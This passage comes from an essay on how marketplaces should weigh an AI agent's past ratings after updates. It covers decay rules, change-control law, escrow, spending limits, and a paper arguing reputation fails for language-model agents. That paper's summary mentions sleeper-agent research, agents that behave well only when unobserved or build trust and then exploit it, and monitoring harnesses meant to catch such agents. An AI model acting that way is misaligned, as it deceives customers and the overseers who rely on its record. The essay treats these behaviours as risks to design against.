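It also needs a rule for stopping. Suppose it suspends the new version after three failures in those 20 jobs. If the success rate has dropped to 70%, this rule leads to suspension about 96% of the time. If the rate is still 98%, the rule leads to a mistaken suspension less than 1% of the time. A drop to 90% would lead to suspension only about a third of the time, so getting through the 20 jobs without suspension doesn't rule out a moderate decline.

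An operator could still pass the trial with 20 trivial jobs and then take a very large one. To address this, Jøsang and Ismail let a rating's weight depend on the value of the transaction. Under such a rule, processing 20 coffee receipts would do little to show that the agent can handle a year-end reconciliation.

### Three published designs

Researchers have proposed several reputation systems for AI agents that eventually give an old record less weight. They differ mainly in what triggers the reduction.

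*Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (Mittal, 2026) proposes a rule that amounts to setting *w* to 0 when an agent's underlying model changes. The earlier evidence expires, and the agent has to prove itself again on a new test. Each agent would publish a claim, such as 91% reliability on a named test, along with the version that earned it and an expiry date. The title refers to a market in which good sellers leave because buyers can't tell good used cars from bad ones. Mittal thinks agents that advertise their skills to other agents face the same problem.

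Mittal proves that honest advertising can survive if providers lose more than they gain by faking a skill. In a simulation illustrating this, each provider was right either 55% or 92% of the time and could lie about which. Overclaiming nearly disappeared once the loss exceeded the gain, as the proof predicted. The simulation used no language models and tested false advertising rather than updates, so it doesn't show whether discarding old evidence works better than discounting it.

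*Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, Ellerm and colleagues, 2026) describes Cairn, a working service that weights ratings by age. Agents rate the tools, data sources and other agents they deal with. Each rating loses half its weight every three days, and the score of an agent with no recent ratings drifts back towards 0.5. This works well for anything with a constant stream of users. By Cairn's formula, an agent with 500 jobs a week and a 98% success rate would score about 0.97. The bookkeeping agent, with one job a day, would score only about 0.71, because its ratings never add up to more than five at full weight. Ratings also lose weight even when the agent hasn't changed, and on the morning after a model swap the agent still has its old score.

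Chard and colleagues tested Cairn in simulations with liars, slanderers, colluding groups and agents that behaved well at first and then turned bad. This last attack is the closest to a configuration swap, and Cairn detected 95% of cases before the simulation ended. False accusations rose sharply when there were about as many slanderers as honest raters. In a separate study of 5,000 agents on a social network, Cairn's ratings distinguished good comments from bad ones, but the study didn't cover updates.

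When the simulated agents refused to use anyone with a low score, detection of liars fell from nearly perfect to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. Nobody hired the suspects, so there were no new ratings to expose them. Even with limits on its early jobs, an updated agent needs some work, because its record can't recover or get worse without new ratings.

*Deliberative Curation* (Johnson, 2026) sets rules for agents that jointly decide what goes into a shared knowledge base. Its system also discounts old evidence over time, but it shrinks the good and bad counts together, including the two imaginary starting jobs. An inactive agent therefore keeps its score while the amount of evidence behind it falls. After about 230 rounds without activity, the bookkeeping agent would still have 0.975, supported by a tenth of the evidence. This is arguably less misleading than letting the score drift towards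 0.5, provided customers can see how little evidence is left. Johnson also sorts agents into tiers. Newcomers get little influence and low-stakes work until they have a record, and an agent that malfunctions can be put in a temporary quarantine that doesn't count as a punishment. A marketplace could treat a doubtful update the same way.

Johnson simulated 100 agents, some of which voted maliciously, copied the most reputable voter, or built up trust and then exploited it. With moderate opposition, 82.6% of the items his system accepted were good, compared with 79.1% for a simple majority vote. With heavy opposition, the figures were 80.7% and 74.0%. His penalties didn't take effect in any run, and he didn't try different rates of decay or test the quarantine separately.

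| Design | What reduces the old record | Attacks simulated | Left untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mittal | A new version | False claims of skill | Updates, and real agents |
| Cairn | Time, with a three-day half-life | Lying, slander, collusion, good behaviour followed by bad | A reported change of model |
| Johnson | Time, with the score kept | Malicious and copied votes, trust built up and then exploited | Penalties, quarantine and the rate of decay |

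A marketplace that learns about updates should use Mittal's trigger, because it acts on the day the evidence becomes weaker. The marketplace can then give the old record less weight instead of deleting it. It shouldn't routinely add time decay as well. Reznik shows that if the new version's success rate is steady, a constant weight works about as well as any schedule, since the new ratings already dilute the old ones. Decay is a useful fallback where changes go unreported, with a half-life that suits the trade, such as months for bookkeeping.

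### Two legal models of permitted change

Regulators have had to decide which changes to an approved product need a new approval. In the United States, the maker of a medical device that uses AI can get future changes approved in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The Food and Drug Administration's current guidance is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). According to the law firm Knobbe Martens, the plan describes what the maker will change and how it will assess the changes. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, explain that the maker can then make each covered change without a new marketing application. The guidance also sets out when a change still needs a new application.

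The EU's AI Act makes a similar distinction for high-risk systems. Article 3(23) defines a "substantial modification" as a change made after the system goes on the market or into service that the provider's original assessment didn't foresee or plan, and that affects the system's compliance with the Act or alters the purpose it was assessed for. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after such a modification. If a system continues to learn in use, changes that the provider specified in advance and documented don't count as substantial. An amending law has postponed the high-risk duties until 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026). Even then, they probably won't cover the bookkeeping agent, because bookkeeping isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

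An agent registry could use the same kind of advance plan. When the operator first lists the bookkeeping agent, it would state which changes it expects to make, which test it will run, and how large a drop in the score it will accept. The registry would agree then how much the old record will count after an update that passes. This avoids an argument at each update and stops the operator from choosing an easy test after seeing the results. The registry could also consider changes in purpose, as the EU does. If the agent starts paying invoices as well as recording them, its 200 ratings don't measure how well it handles payments, even if the model is the same.

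The comparison fails in several places. A regulator has specialists who read each plan, whereas a registry may have thousands of agents and nobody to read their plans. An operator could write "we may switch to any newer model" and claim to have foreseen every change. A device maker usually controls its own software, but an agent's operator rents a model that the provider can change or withdraw, so the operator can't promise much about future versions. And both legal systems have rules for whether a product needs a new review, but not for how far last year's results predict this year's.

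### Suggested treatment for common changes

The weights in this table are judgements. They assume a record of about 200 ratings, errors that cost money but can be corrected, and an operator who reports changes.

| Change | Suggested treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Wording fix in the instructions | *w* = 1 after someone reads the edit and runs a short test | A reader can see what changed, and a penalty would discourage small repairs |
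| Rule removed from the instructions | *w* = 1 for jobs the rule never affected, 0.1 for the rest | A short edit can remove the check that prevented the worst errors |
| New tool | *w* = 1 for jobs that don't use it, 0.1 for jobs that do, with a limit on their size | The old ratings contain no evidence about the tool, and it may give the agent new access |
| New model, well tested | *w* from the worse end of the test interval, up to 0.5 and 100 old jobs | The test may have missed something, so new ratings should be able to take over |
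| New model, little or no testing | *w* = 0.1, with at most 20 old jobs counted and limits on the first 20 new ones | The same operator chose it, which is weak evidence that it works |
| New owner, same configuration | *w* = 1 with a notice of the sale, a new operator record, and at most 0.1 for any change of model or code in the first six months | The work should be the same at first, but the buyer may have other plans |
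| Change that the operator hid | *w* = 0 | Hiding a change has to cost more than reporting it |

The six-month period for a new owner is a rough guess, but it would have covered the harmful updates to both QuickLens and The Great Suspender.

The marketplace should multiply the weights of successive changes. Ten updates with a weight of 0.9 each leave the original ratings with a weight of about 0.35, so an operator gains little by splitting a large change into small ones. Ibrahim and Chen's method allows a separate weight for each earlier study, and the marketplace can keep a separate record for each version in the same way. If the operator goes back to the old model with everything else unchanged, the old ratings describe the running agent again and return at full weight, which gives the operator a good reason to undo a bad update quickly.

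## Decide when past ratings should not be used at all

A carry-over weight above zero assumes that the old ratings are useful. In *Dissociative Identity*, a paper from a June 2026 conference on fairness and accountability in computing, Hu and colleagues argue that an AI agent's ratings are misleading even before anyone updates the agent. They argue that reputation works only on a certain kind of subject, and that agents built on language models aren't that kind.

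### What reputation needs

Hu and colleagues draw on biology, game theory and economics to list eight conditions that a reputation system depends on. Here is how they apply to a human bookkeeper and to the bookkeeping agent.

| Condition | The human bookkeeper | The agent |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting identity | She is the same person next year | The old name may cover a new model, memory and instructions |
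| Continuity of behaviour | She works much as she did before | It may work differently after a change |
| Repeated dealings | She expects to deal with the same clients again | A different configuration may do the next job |
| Memory | She remembers a complaint, and so does the market | The operator can delete the complaint from its memory |
| Observable conduct | Clients can see her work and report on it | It may behave differently when nobody is checking |
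| Sensitivity to punishment | Losing clients hurts her | Bad ratings don't change its weights |
| Costly identity | She can't easily become someone else | A new name costs almost nothing |
| Social learning | Other bookkeepers hear what happened and take more care | Other agents don't hear about it |

Hu and colleagues trace all eight to the human body, which lasts, can suffer and is impossible to copy cheaply. Some of the conditions have a mathematical form. In a model by Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund, people help strangers who have a good name, at a cost *c* to themselves and a benefit *b* to the stranger. Cooperation can last only if the chance *q* of knowing a stranger's reputation satisfies

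*q* > *c*/*b*

If helping costs $20 and is worth $100, people need to know the stranger's reputation more than a fifth of the time.

### Four features and four failures

Four features of language-model agents are supposed to break these conditions:

- An agent is an assembly of replaceable parts.
- Its persona is easy to change, and can shift in ordinary use. In one study that the paper cites, therapy-style and philosophical conversations made models drift from their trained character about seven times faster.
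- Its memory is detachable, and its weights stay fixed while it works. Suppose an operator writes into the agent's context that it has been to jail for misconduct. The agent may produce an apology, but the lesson disappears when the operator clears the context.
- It is easy to copy and replace. Outsiders can sometimes imitate a model closely just by sending it requests and training another model on the replies.

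An agent's parts can be replaced and the agent is easy to copy, so its name doesn't identify what did the work. Hu and colleagues call this a failure of identifiability. An operator can change the configuration behind a well-rated name, abandon a badly rated one, or copy a trusted agent and alter the copy. Their paper also cites a proof that no useful reputation formula can resist fake IDs if it treats every agent alike.

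An agent's past conduct is a poor guide to its future behaviour because its parts can be replaced and its persona can shift. Some agents may also behave well only until a particular situation arises. In experiments with "sleeper agents", researchers trained models to switch to harmful behaviour when a trigger appeared, and later safety training didn't remove this behaviour. Hu and colleagues conclude that reputation scores are systematically misleading for agents, not just imprecise as they are for people.

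Customers may trust a score that isn't credible. For example, an agent could do a thousand trivial jobs in a few hours and use that record to win one valuable job. A respected score can also shift blame away from the operator, and a marketplace that displays one may face less pressure to impose real controls.

The remaining failure is of "rehabilitability", meaning that punishment can't reform the agent. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart discussed four reasons to punish, and the paper argues none applies. The agent carries no fear of punishment from one session to the next, so the threat doesn't deter it. If it can't suffer, punishment can't give it what it deserves. Deleting it doesn't stop the operator from starting an identical copy in seconds. And it doesn't grow morally, because any retraining is technical work by the operator.

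### The comparison with dissociative identity disorder

The paper's title refers to dissociative identity disorder, in which a person has two or more distinct personality states and recurrent gaps in memory. Hu and colleagues compare rating an agent to giving a credit score to someone with the disorder, because the name stays the same while the conduct behind it may change. Courts have long disagreed about whether to hold each personality state responsible separately, treat the states as symptoms, or hold the whole person responsible.

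One objection is that the comparison trivialises the suffering of people with the disorder. The paper's reply is that the comparison is about the problem of assigning responsibility, not the experience of the disorder. But the credit-score example could still suggest to readers that people with the disorder are bad borrowers, and the paper contains no evidence about how reliably they repay loans. The argument doesn't need the comparison, because it rests on features of software that anyone can check. The court cases are also about blame, which is only one of the two purposes of ratings.

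### Prediction doesn't require an agent that minds

The eight conditions conflate what ratings need to punish an agent with what they need to predict its work. Drivers' reports of breakdowns help people choose a car, even though a car can't respond to a bad review. To predict the bookkeeping agent's work, a customer needs to know which configuration earned the ratings, that it still behaves in much the same way, and that clients reported their results honestly. The agent doesn't have to suffer from bad ratings or learn from what happened to other agents. Fake ratings are still easy to post if people can create new names freely, unless the marketplace accepts ratings only from paying customers.

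Hu and colleagues partly accept this. They distinguish trust, which involves expectations about somebody's commitments, from reliance, which requires only statistical regularity. They call trust in an agent's reputation impossible but say that reliance on it is "degraded". "Degraded" could mean slightly or completely, and only measurement can show which. The model swaps that Kang and colleagues tested changed policy compliance by at most 3.3 percentage points, which is a reason to discount old ratings but hardly to ignore them.

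The paper describes the identifiability score of zero in Perrier and Bennett's experiments as its strongest evidence of unstable identity, but an agent with that score could still plan well.

The paper also considers the objection that product reviews work well online. It replies that products are physically stable and manufacturers are liable for defects, whereas an operator can change an agent without disclosing it. This reply is good where changes go undisclosed, but much weaker where the marketplace requires operators to report changes and attaches each rating to a version.

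Deception is a more serious problem. If an agent does small jobs well and then steals from its first large client, its record is worse than useless because it helped to attract that client. But this mainly affects jobs that differ from the earlier ones. If the past 200 jobs were paid work for real clients, and the next is of the same type and size, a deceptive agent would need some way to distinguish it from the earlier jobs.

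### When the operator can't be the one punished

An agent doesn't have to fear bad ratings if its operator does. Hu and colleagues agree that holding the operator accountable works for many services today, but they expect it to become harder as agents act more independently. They describe three levels:

1. An identifiable operator runs the agent and can bear the consequences. The bookkeeping agent is at this level.
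2. Work passes through a long chain of agents, so the person who takes the blame may have had little understanding or control of what happened. The paper borrows the term "moral crumple zone" for this person, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.
3. Nobody is responsible. Another agent may have started this one, or its operator may have abandoned it while it was still running. An agent could also earn enough to pay for its own computing.

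At the second level, the bookkeeping agent might pass foreign invoices to another company's translation agent, which hires a third company's agent to convert the currencies. If the converted amount is wrong, the client may not know that the other two companies exist. Srinivasan (2026) describes how developers already combine different companies' agents in this way, and argues that the liability rules now under discussion assume a single agent.

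Hu and colleagues say the market is moving towards the second and third levels. They point to agents on blockchains that already control their own wallets, but they don't estimate how common these are. A marketplace can respond by refusing agents without an identified operator and by making each operator answerable for any agents that its own agent hires, much as builders are answerable to a homeowner for the electrician they hire.

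Another of the paper's replies helps the case for judging operators. Corporations have reputations even though they have no bodies. Hu and colleagues explain this by pointing to the people behind a corporation, since shareholders can lose money, employees can lose their jobs and executives can face prosecution. Many agents are operated by corporations like these.

The paper also gives reasons to doubt that better technology will solve the problem. An operator could still replace a safer model. A model that kept learning from its mistakes might respond to punishment, but its behaviour would also keep changing, so its past results could become a worse guide to what it will do next. That seems right, and customers would need fresh evidence about such an agent even if its operator changed nothing.

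### A remedy that uses reputation

Hu and colleagues want to replace reputation with a "harness" of three controls. Configuration binding ties an agent's ID cryptographically to the model, instructions, tools and memory that are running. Monitoring software compares what the agent does with what its operator declared it would do. If the two differ, the harness automatically restricts the agent, isolates it or shuts it down.

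Under configuration binding, any change triggers a new evaluation and a "reputation reset". Resetting would be pointless if the ratings had always been uninformative. It makes sense if ratings earned under one configuration predict that configuration's later work reasonably well but are much less reliable for its replacement.

They might reply that binding comes first and gives the agent the stability that reputation needs. They say something similar about RepuNet, a reputation system for simulated agents, which they accept works because the simulation gives its agents lasting identities and stable configurations. This is a reasonable objection to rating a name without knowing what runs behind it, but keeping separate ratings for each version already addresses much of it.

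Applied literally, the reset would also erase the bookkeeping agent's record after every job, because its memory keeps changing. Hu and colleagues list how finely to define a configuration among the unsolved questions.

Their argument is most persuasive when the marketplace can't see changes to an agent or can't find its operator, or when a single failure would do more damage than any later punishment could make up for. In those cases a customer needs protection that doesn't depend on the agent's past record.

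### What can take the place of ratings

Five safeguards can protect a customer who knows nothing about an agent's record. They differ in who pays when something goes wrong and in how an update to the agent affects each safeguard.

| Safeguard | Who bears the loss | What happens when the operator updates the agent |
|---|---|---|
| A legally identified operator | The operator, if it is liable and can pay; otherwise the customer | The same operator remains answerable, whatever it runs |
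| A company run by AIs | The company, up to its assets, and sometimes its human owners | The company keeps its debts and contracts |
| Payment held until someone checks the work | The operator loses its fee, and the customer bears any further damage | Nothing changes, because every job gets its own check |
| Narrow permissions | The customer, up to the limits she set, unless the operator agrees to pay | The limits still apply, though she may want to review them |
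| Limits on payments to unknown agents | The customers who paid, up to a shared limit | The new version keeps the limit that the old one earned |

**A legally identified operator.** *Agentic AI in Payments* (2026) is a working paper from the Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF), which oversees a worldwide system of ID numbers for companies and other organisations. In a post on the foundation's blog, *When AI agents transact, who stands behind them?*, Kech (2026) argues that the law already assigns responsibility for what agents do, but that there is no fast way to prove which organisation is responsible for an agent and who authorised it.

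The working paper proposes a digital credential to do this. In its main example, a company's chief financial officer has a credential that proves her role. She uses it to issue a mandate that lets an agent exchange currency up to a fixed amount until a fixed date. When the agent asks a payment firm to make a transfer, it presents the whole chain, from the company to the officer to the mandate. The firm checks each link and confirms that nobody has revoked the mandate and that the transfer is within its limits. The firm keeps the account passwords, so the agent never needs them.

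This proves who gave the agent its authority, but not who has to pay for a mistake. One contributor to the paper, Thomas Hardjono of MIT, counts five parties to a typical payment by an agent: the consumer, the AI provider, the cloud company, the payment startup and the bank. Their obligations are unclear by default. GLEIF also reports that some lawyers expect courts to look first at the terms of service, which tend to make the user responsible. A customer should therefore get the operator to accept liability in writing before handing over her accounts.

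For updates, GLEIF suggests keeping the agent's core identifier and recording changes in a separate layer, along with when each configuration had authority to act. It says that proving which configuration is running when a payment is made is still an open problem. GLEIF has an interest in a solution built on its own identifiers, and a marketplace could get much of the same benefit by checking company registers and requiring a signed contract.

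**A company run by AIs.** Arbel and colleagues don't think that pursuing the humans behind an agent will always be enough. They compare relying on that alone to a legal system that could punish Wal-Mart for an employee's violent crime but couldn't punish the employee. They propose a company, the A-corp, with human owners and AI managers. It would hold money and computing power in its own name, and customers could sue it.

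An action would legally count as the company's only if it carried the company's secure digital certificate. The AI managers could give other AIs narrow permission to use that certificate. Since an AI needs computing power for almost any goal, Arbel and colleagues expect the managers to avoid fines and to keep out AIs that might waste the company's assets. Companies with careless managers would eventually run out of money. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (2026), a short account of the proposal, adds that a company's assets could be confiscated because they would be listed under its name.

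The human owners could also be responsible where they could reasonably have prevented the harm. Otherwise, the customer's compensation depends on what the company owns. A company with $5,000 can't pay for a $40,000 mistake, so a marketplace would want it to hold a minimum amount or carry insurance. Hu and colleagues point out that insurers don't yet have the actuarial methods to cover agents. They still see the A-corp as a useful complement to their own argument, because law and ownership might create the stable subject that an agent lacks. If that worked, customers could keep ratings of the company. But the A-corp would need new law, so a marketplace can't rely on it in 2026.

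**Escrow** holds payment until someone checks the work, and it is available now. Suppose a client pays the marketplace $500 for 1,000 ledger entries, and an accountant checks 50 of them at random before the marketplace releases the money. The accountant has about a 79% chance of finding at least one error if 30 entries are wrong, but only about a 40% chance if 10 are wrong. Software can check some things more thoroughly, such as whether the ledger matches the bank statement.

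Escrow works best when errors show up quickly and cost no more than the fee. If bad entries lead to a $3,000 tax penalty, getting the $500 fee back covers only a sixth, and a stake from the operator would have to cover the rest. An honest operator also has to wait for its money, and somebody has to settle the dispute if a client wrongly claims the work is bad.

A client can give an agent narrow permissions, such as limits on which suppliers it can pay and for how long. GLEIF separates permissions that stay fixed from conditions that software has to check at each payment, such as whether a supplier has been added to a sanctions list and how much of the spending limit the agent has used.

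An operator that runs these checks itself could weaken them in the same update that replaces the model. GLEIF discusses several alternatives, including running them at the customer's bank or on the customer's own computers. It also describes a design from the security company Terminal 3. This design treats the AI model as untrusted and lets it only plan, while a separate program on protected hardware holds the passwords, enforces the rules and records every action. The operator could then swap the model without changing the limits.

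Even with a daily payment limit of $2,000, the client could lose $60,000 if nobody notices a problem for 30 days, so she should set a total limit too. Permissions also don't prevent mistakes in work the agent is allowed to do, such as recording a repair as an improvement.

**Limits on payments to unknown agents.** Zhang and colleagues designed the AgentValve system for markets where anyone can register an agent. Participants extend limited amounts of trust to one another. A payment goes through only if one or more chains of trust connect the payer to the payee, with enough unused capacity to cover the amount. The system reserves that capacity until the payer leaves feedback. Good or neutral feedback frees it for another payment, while bad feedback uses it up permanently.

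Suppose honest participants have extended $20 of trust in total to a cheat's agents. The cheat can create 10,000 fake agents that vouch for one another, but any payment from an honest participant still has to cross the links that carry this $20 of trust, so honest participants can't have more than $20 at risk with the cheat at any one time. In tests on a network built from Ethereum transactions, the amount at risk stayed within the limit under attacks with up to 10,000 fake identities. Approving a common payment cost between $0.04 and $0.21.

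A cheat could also hire honest agents and give them bad feedback to destroy the trust between them. Zhang and colleagues allow at most *H* links in a chain, and prove that

trust destroyed ≤ (*H* − 1) × money the cheat has paid to honest agents

If chains can have up to four links, destroying $300 of trust costs the cheat at least $100.

New providers pay a fee for their first link, which comes from an account that everyone assumes to be honest, so somebody has to choose those accounts well. AgentValve pays the provider immediately, so it doesn't refund a customer who gets bad work, and its limit covers the payments but not any damage to her accounts. If the bookkeeping agent has earned $5,000 of trust with its old model, it keeps all $5,000 after switching to a much worse one.

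### What limits don't tell a customer

People who defend reputation can accept all five safeguards and still object that fixed limits don't help a customer choose between agents. Suppose two bookkeeping agents have identified operators and identical permissions. One does 98% of its jobs well and the other 90%, and each bad job costs $150 to put right. Over 100 jobs, the better agent saves the customer $1,200 on average. She can't tell which agent is better from their permissions or their operators' legal names, but she can from enough ratings of the current versions. *Intent, Not Identity* (Reyzelman, 2026) makes a similar point about online identity systems for agents, which can identify an agent but can't show whether to let it in.

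Somebody also has to set the limits. A single limit for every agent will be too low for the good ones or too high for the unknown ones, and an agent's past behavior is the natural evidence for raising its limit. AgentValve already uses this evidence. Good feedback on a payment can create new trust, so reputation in effect becomes a spending limit.

Hu and colleagues prefer monitoring agents to rating them. But their monitoring checks only whether an agent does what its operator declared, and an operator can declare very little. Test jobs could show which of two agents is better, but someone has to pay for them, whereas customers produce ratings during ordinary work.

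The defenders' reply is convincing when a customer is choosing between agents that can each do only modest harm. It is much weaker when one failure could bankrupt her, because a slightly better average outcome wouldn't make up for that.

### How to recognise the case

Four questions help a customer or marketplace decide whether to leave past ratings out.

**Can somebody undo a failure?** An accountant can correct a wrong ledger entry, but nobody can make a stranger forget a client's bank details, and money sent to a fraudster may never be recovered. If a failure would be permanent, the customer should set limits based on how much loss she could bear, even if the agent has perfect ratings.

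**Is anyone liable?** The customer needs an identifiable person or company that has accepted responsibility and has enough money to pay. A wallet address alone isn't enough. If the operator isn't liable, the threat of bad ratings may also have no effect, because the operator can return under another name.

If the operator won't say what the agent runs on, she can't tell which of its ratings describe the current version. A signed version record is weak evidence, but much better than none.

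**Are there enough comparable past jobs?** The calculation for the agent that paid a firm's staff works for other jobs too. If a successful job saves her *G* and a serious failure costs her *L*, then to show with 95% confidence that the agent is worth using, she needs roughly

3*L*/*G*

comparable jobs with no serious failure. If the agent saves her $20 each time it pays an invoice, and a payment to a fraudster would cost $8,000, she needs about 1,200 clean payments by the current version or one that testing has shown to be very similar.

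If a failure would be permanent and the answer to any of the other questions is no, she should ignore the ratings and rely on limits and checks. If somebody can undo the failure, a "no" is usually a reason to give the ratings less weight, but she can still use them to choose between agents.

The answers can differ for two jobs done by the same agent. The bookkeeping agent's 200 ratings may be a good reason to let it sort receipts, because an accountant can fix the errors. But none of those ratings is for paying invoices. If the client also wants it to pay invoices, she could start with a total limit of $500 and a short list of suppliers, and approve each payment herself.
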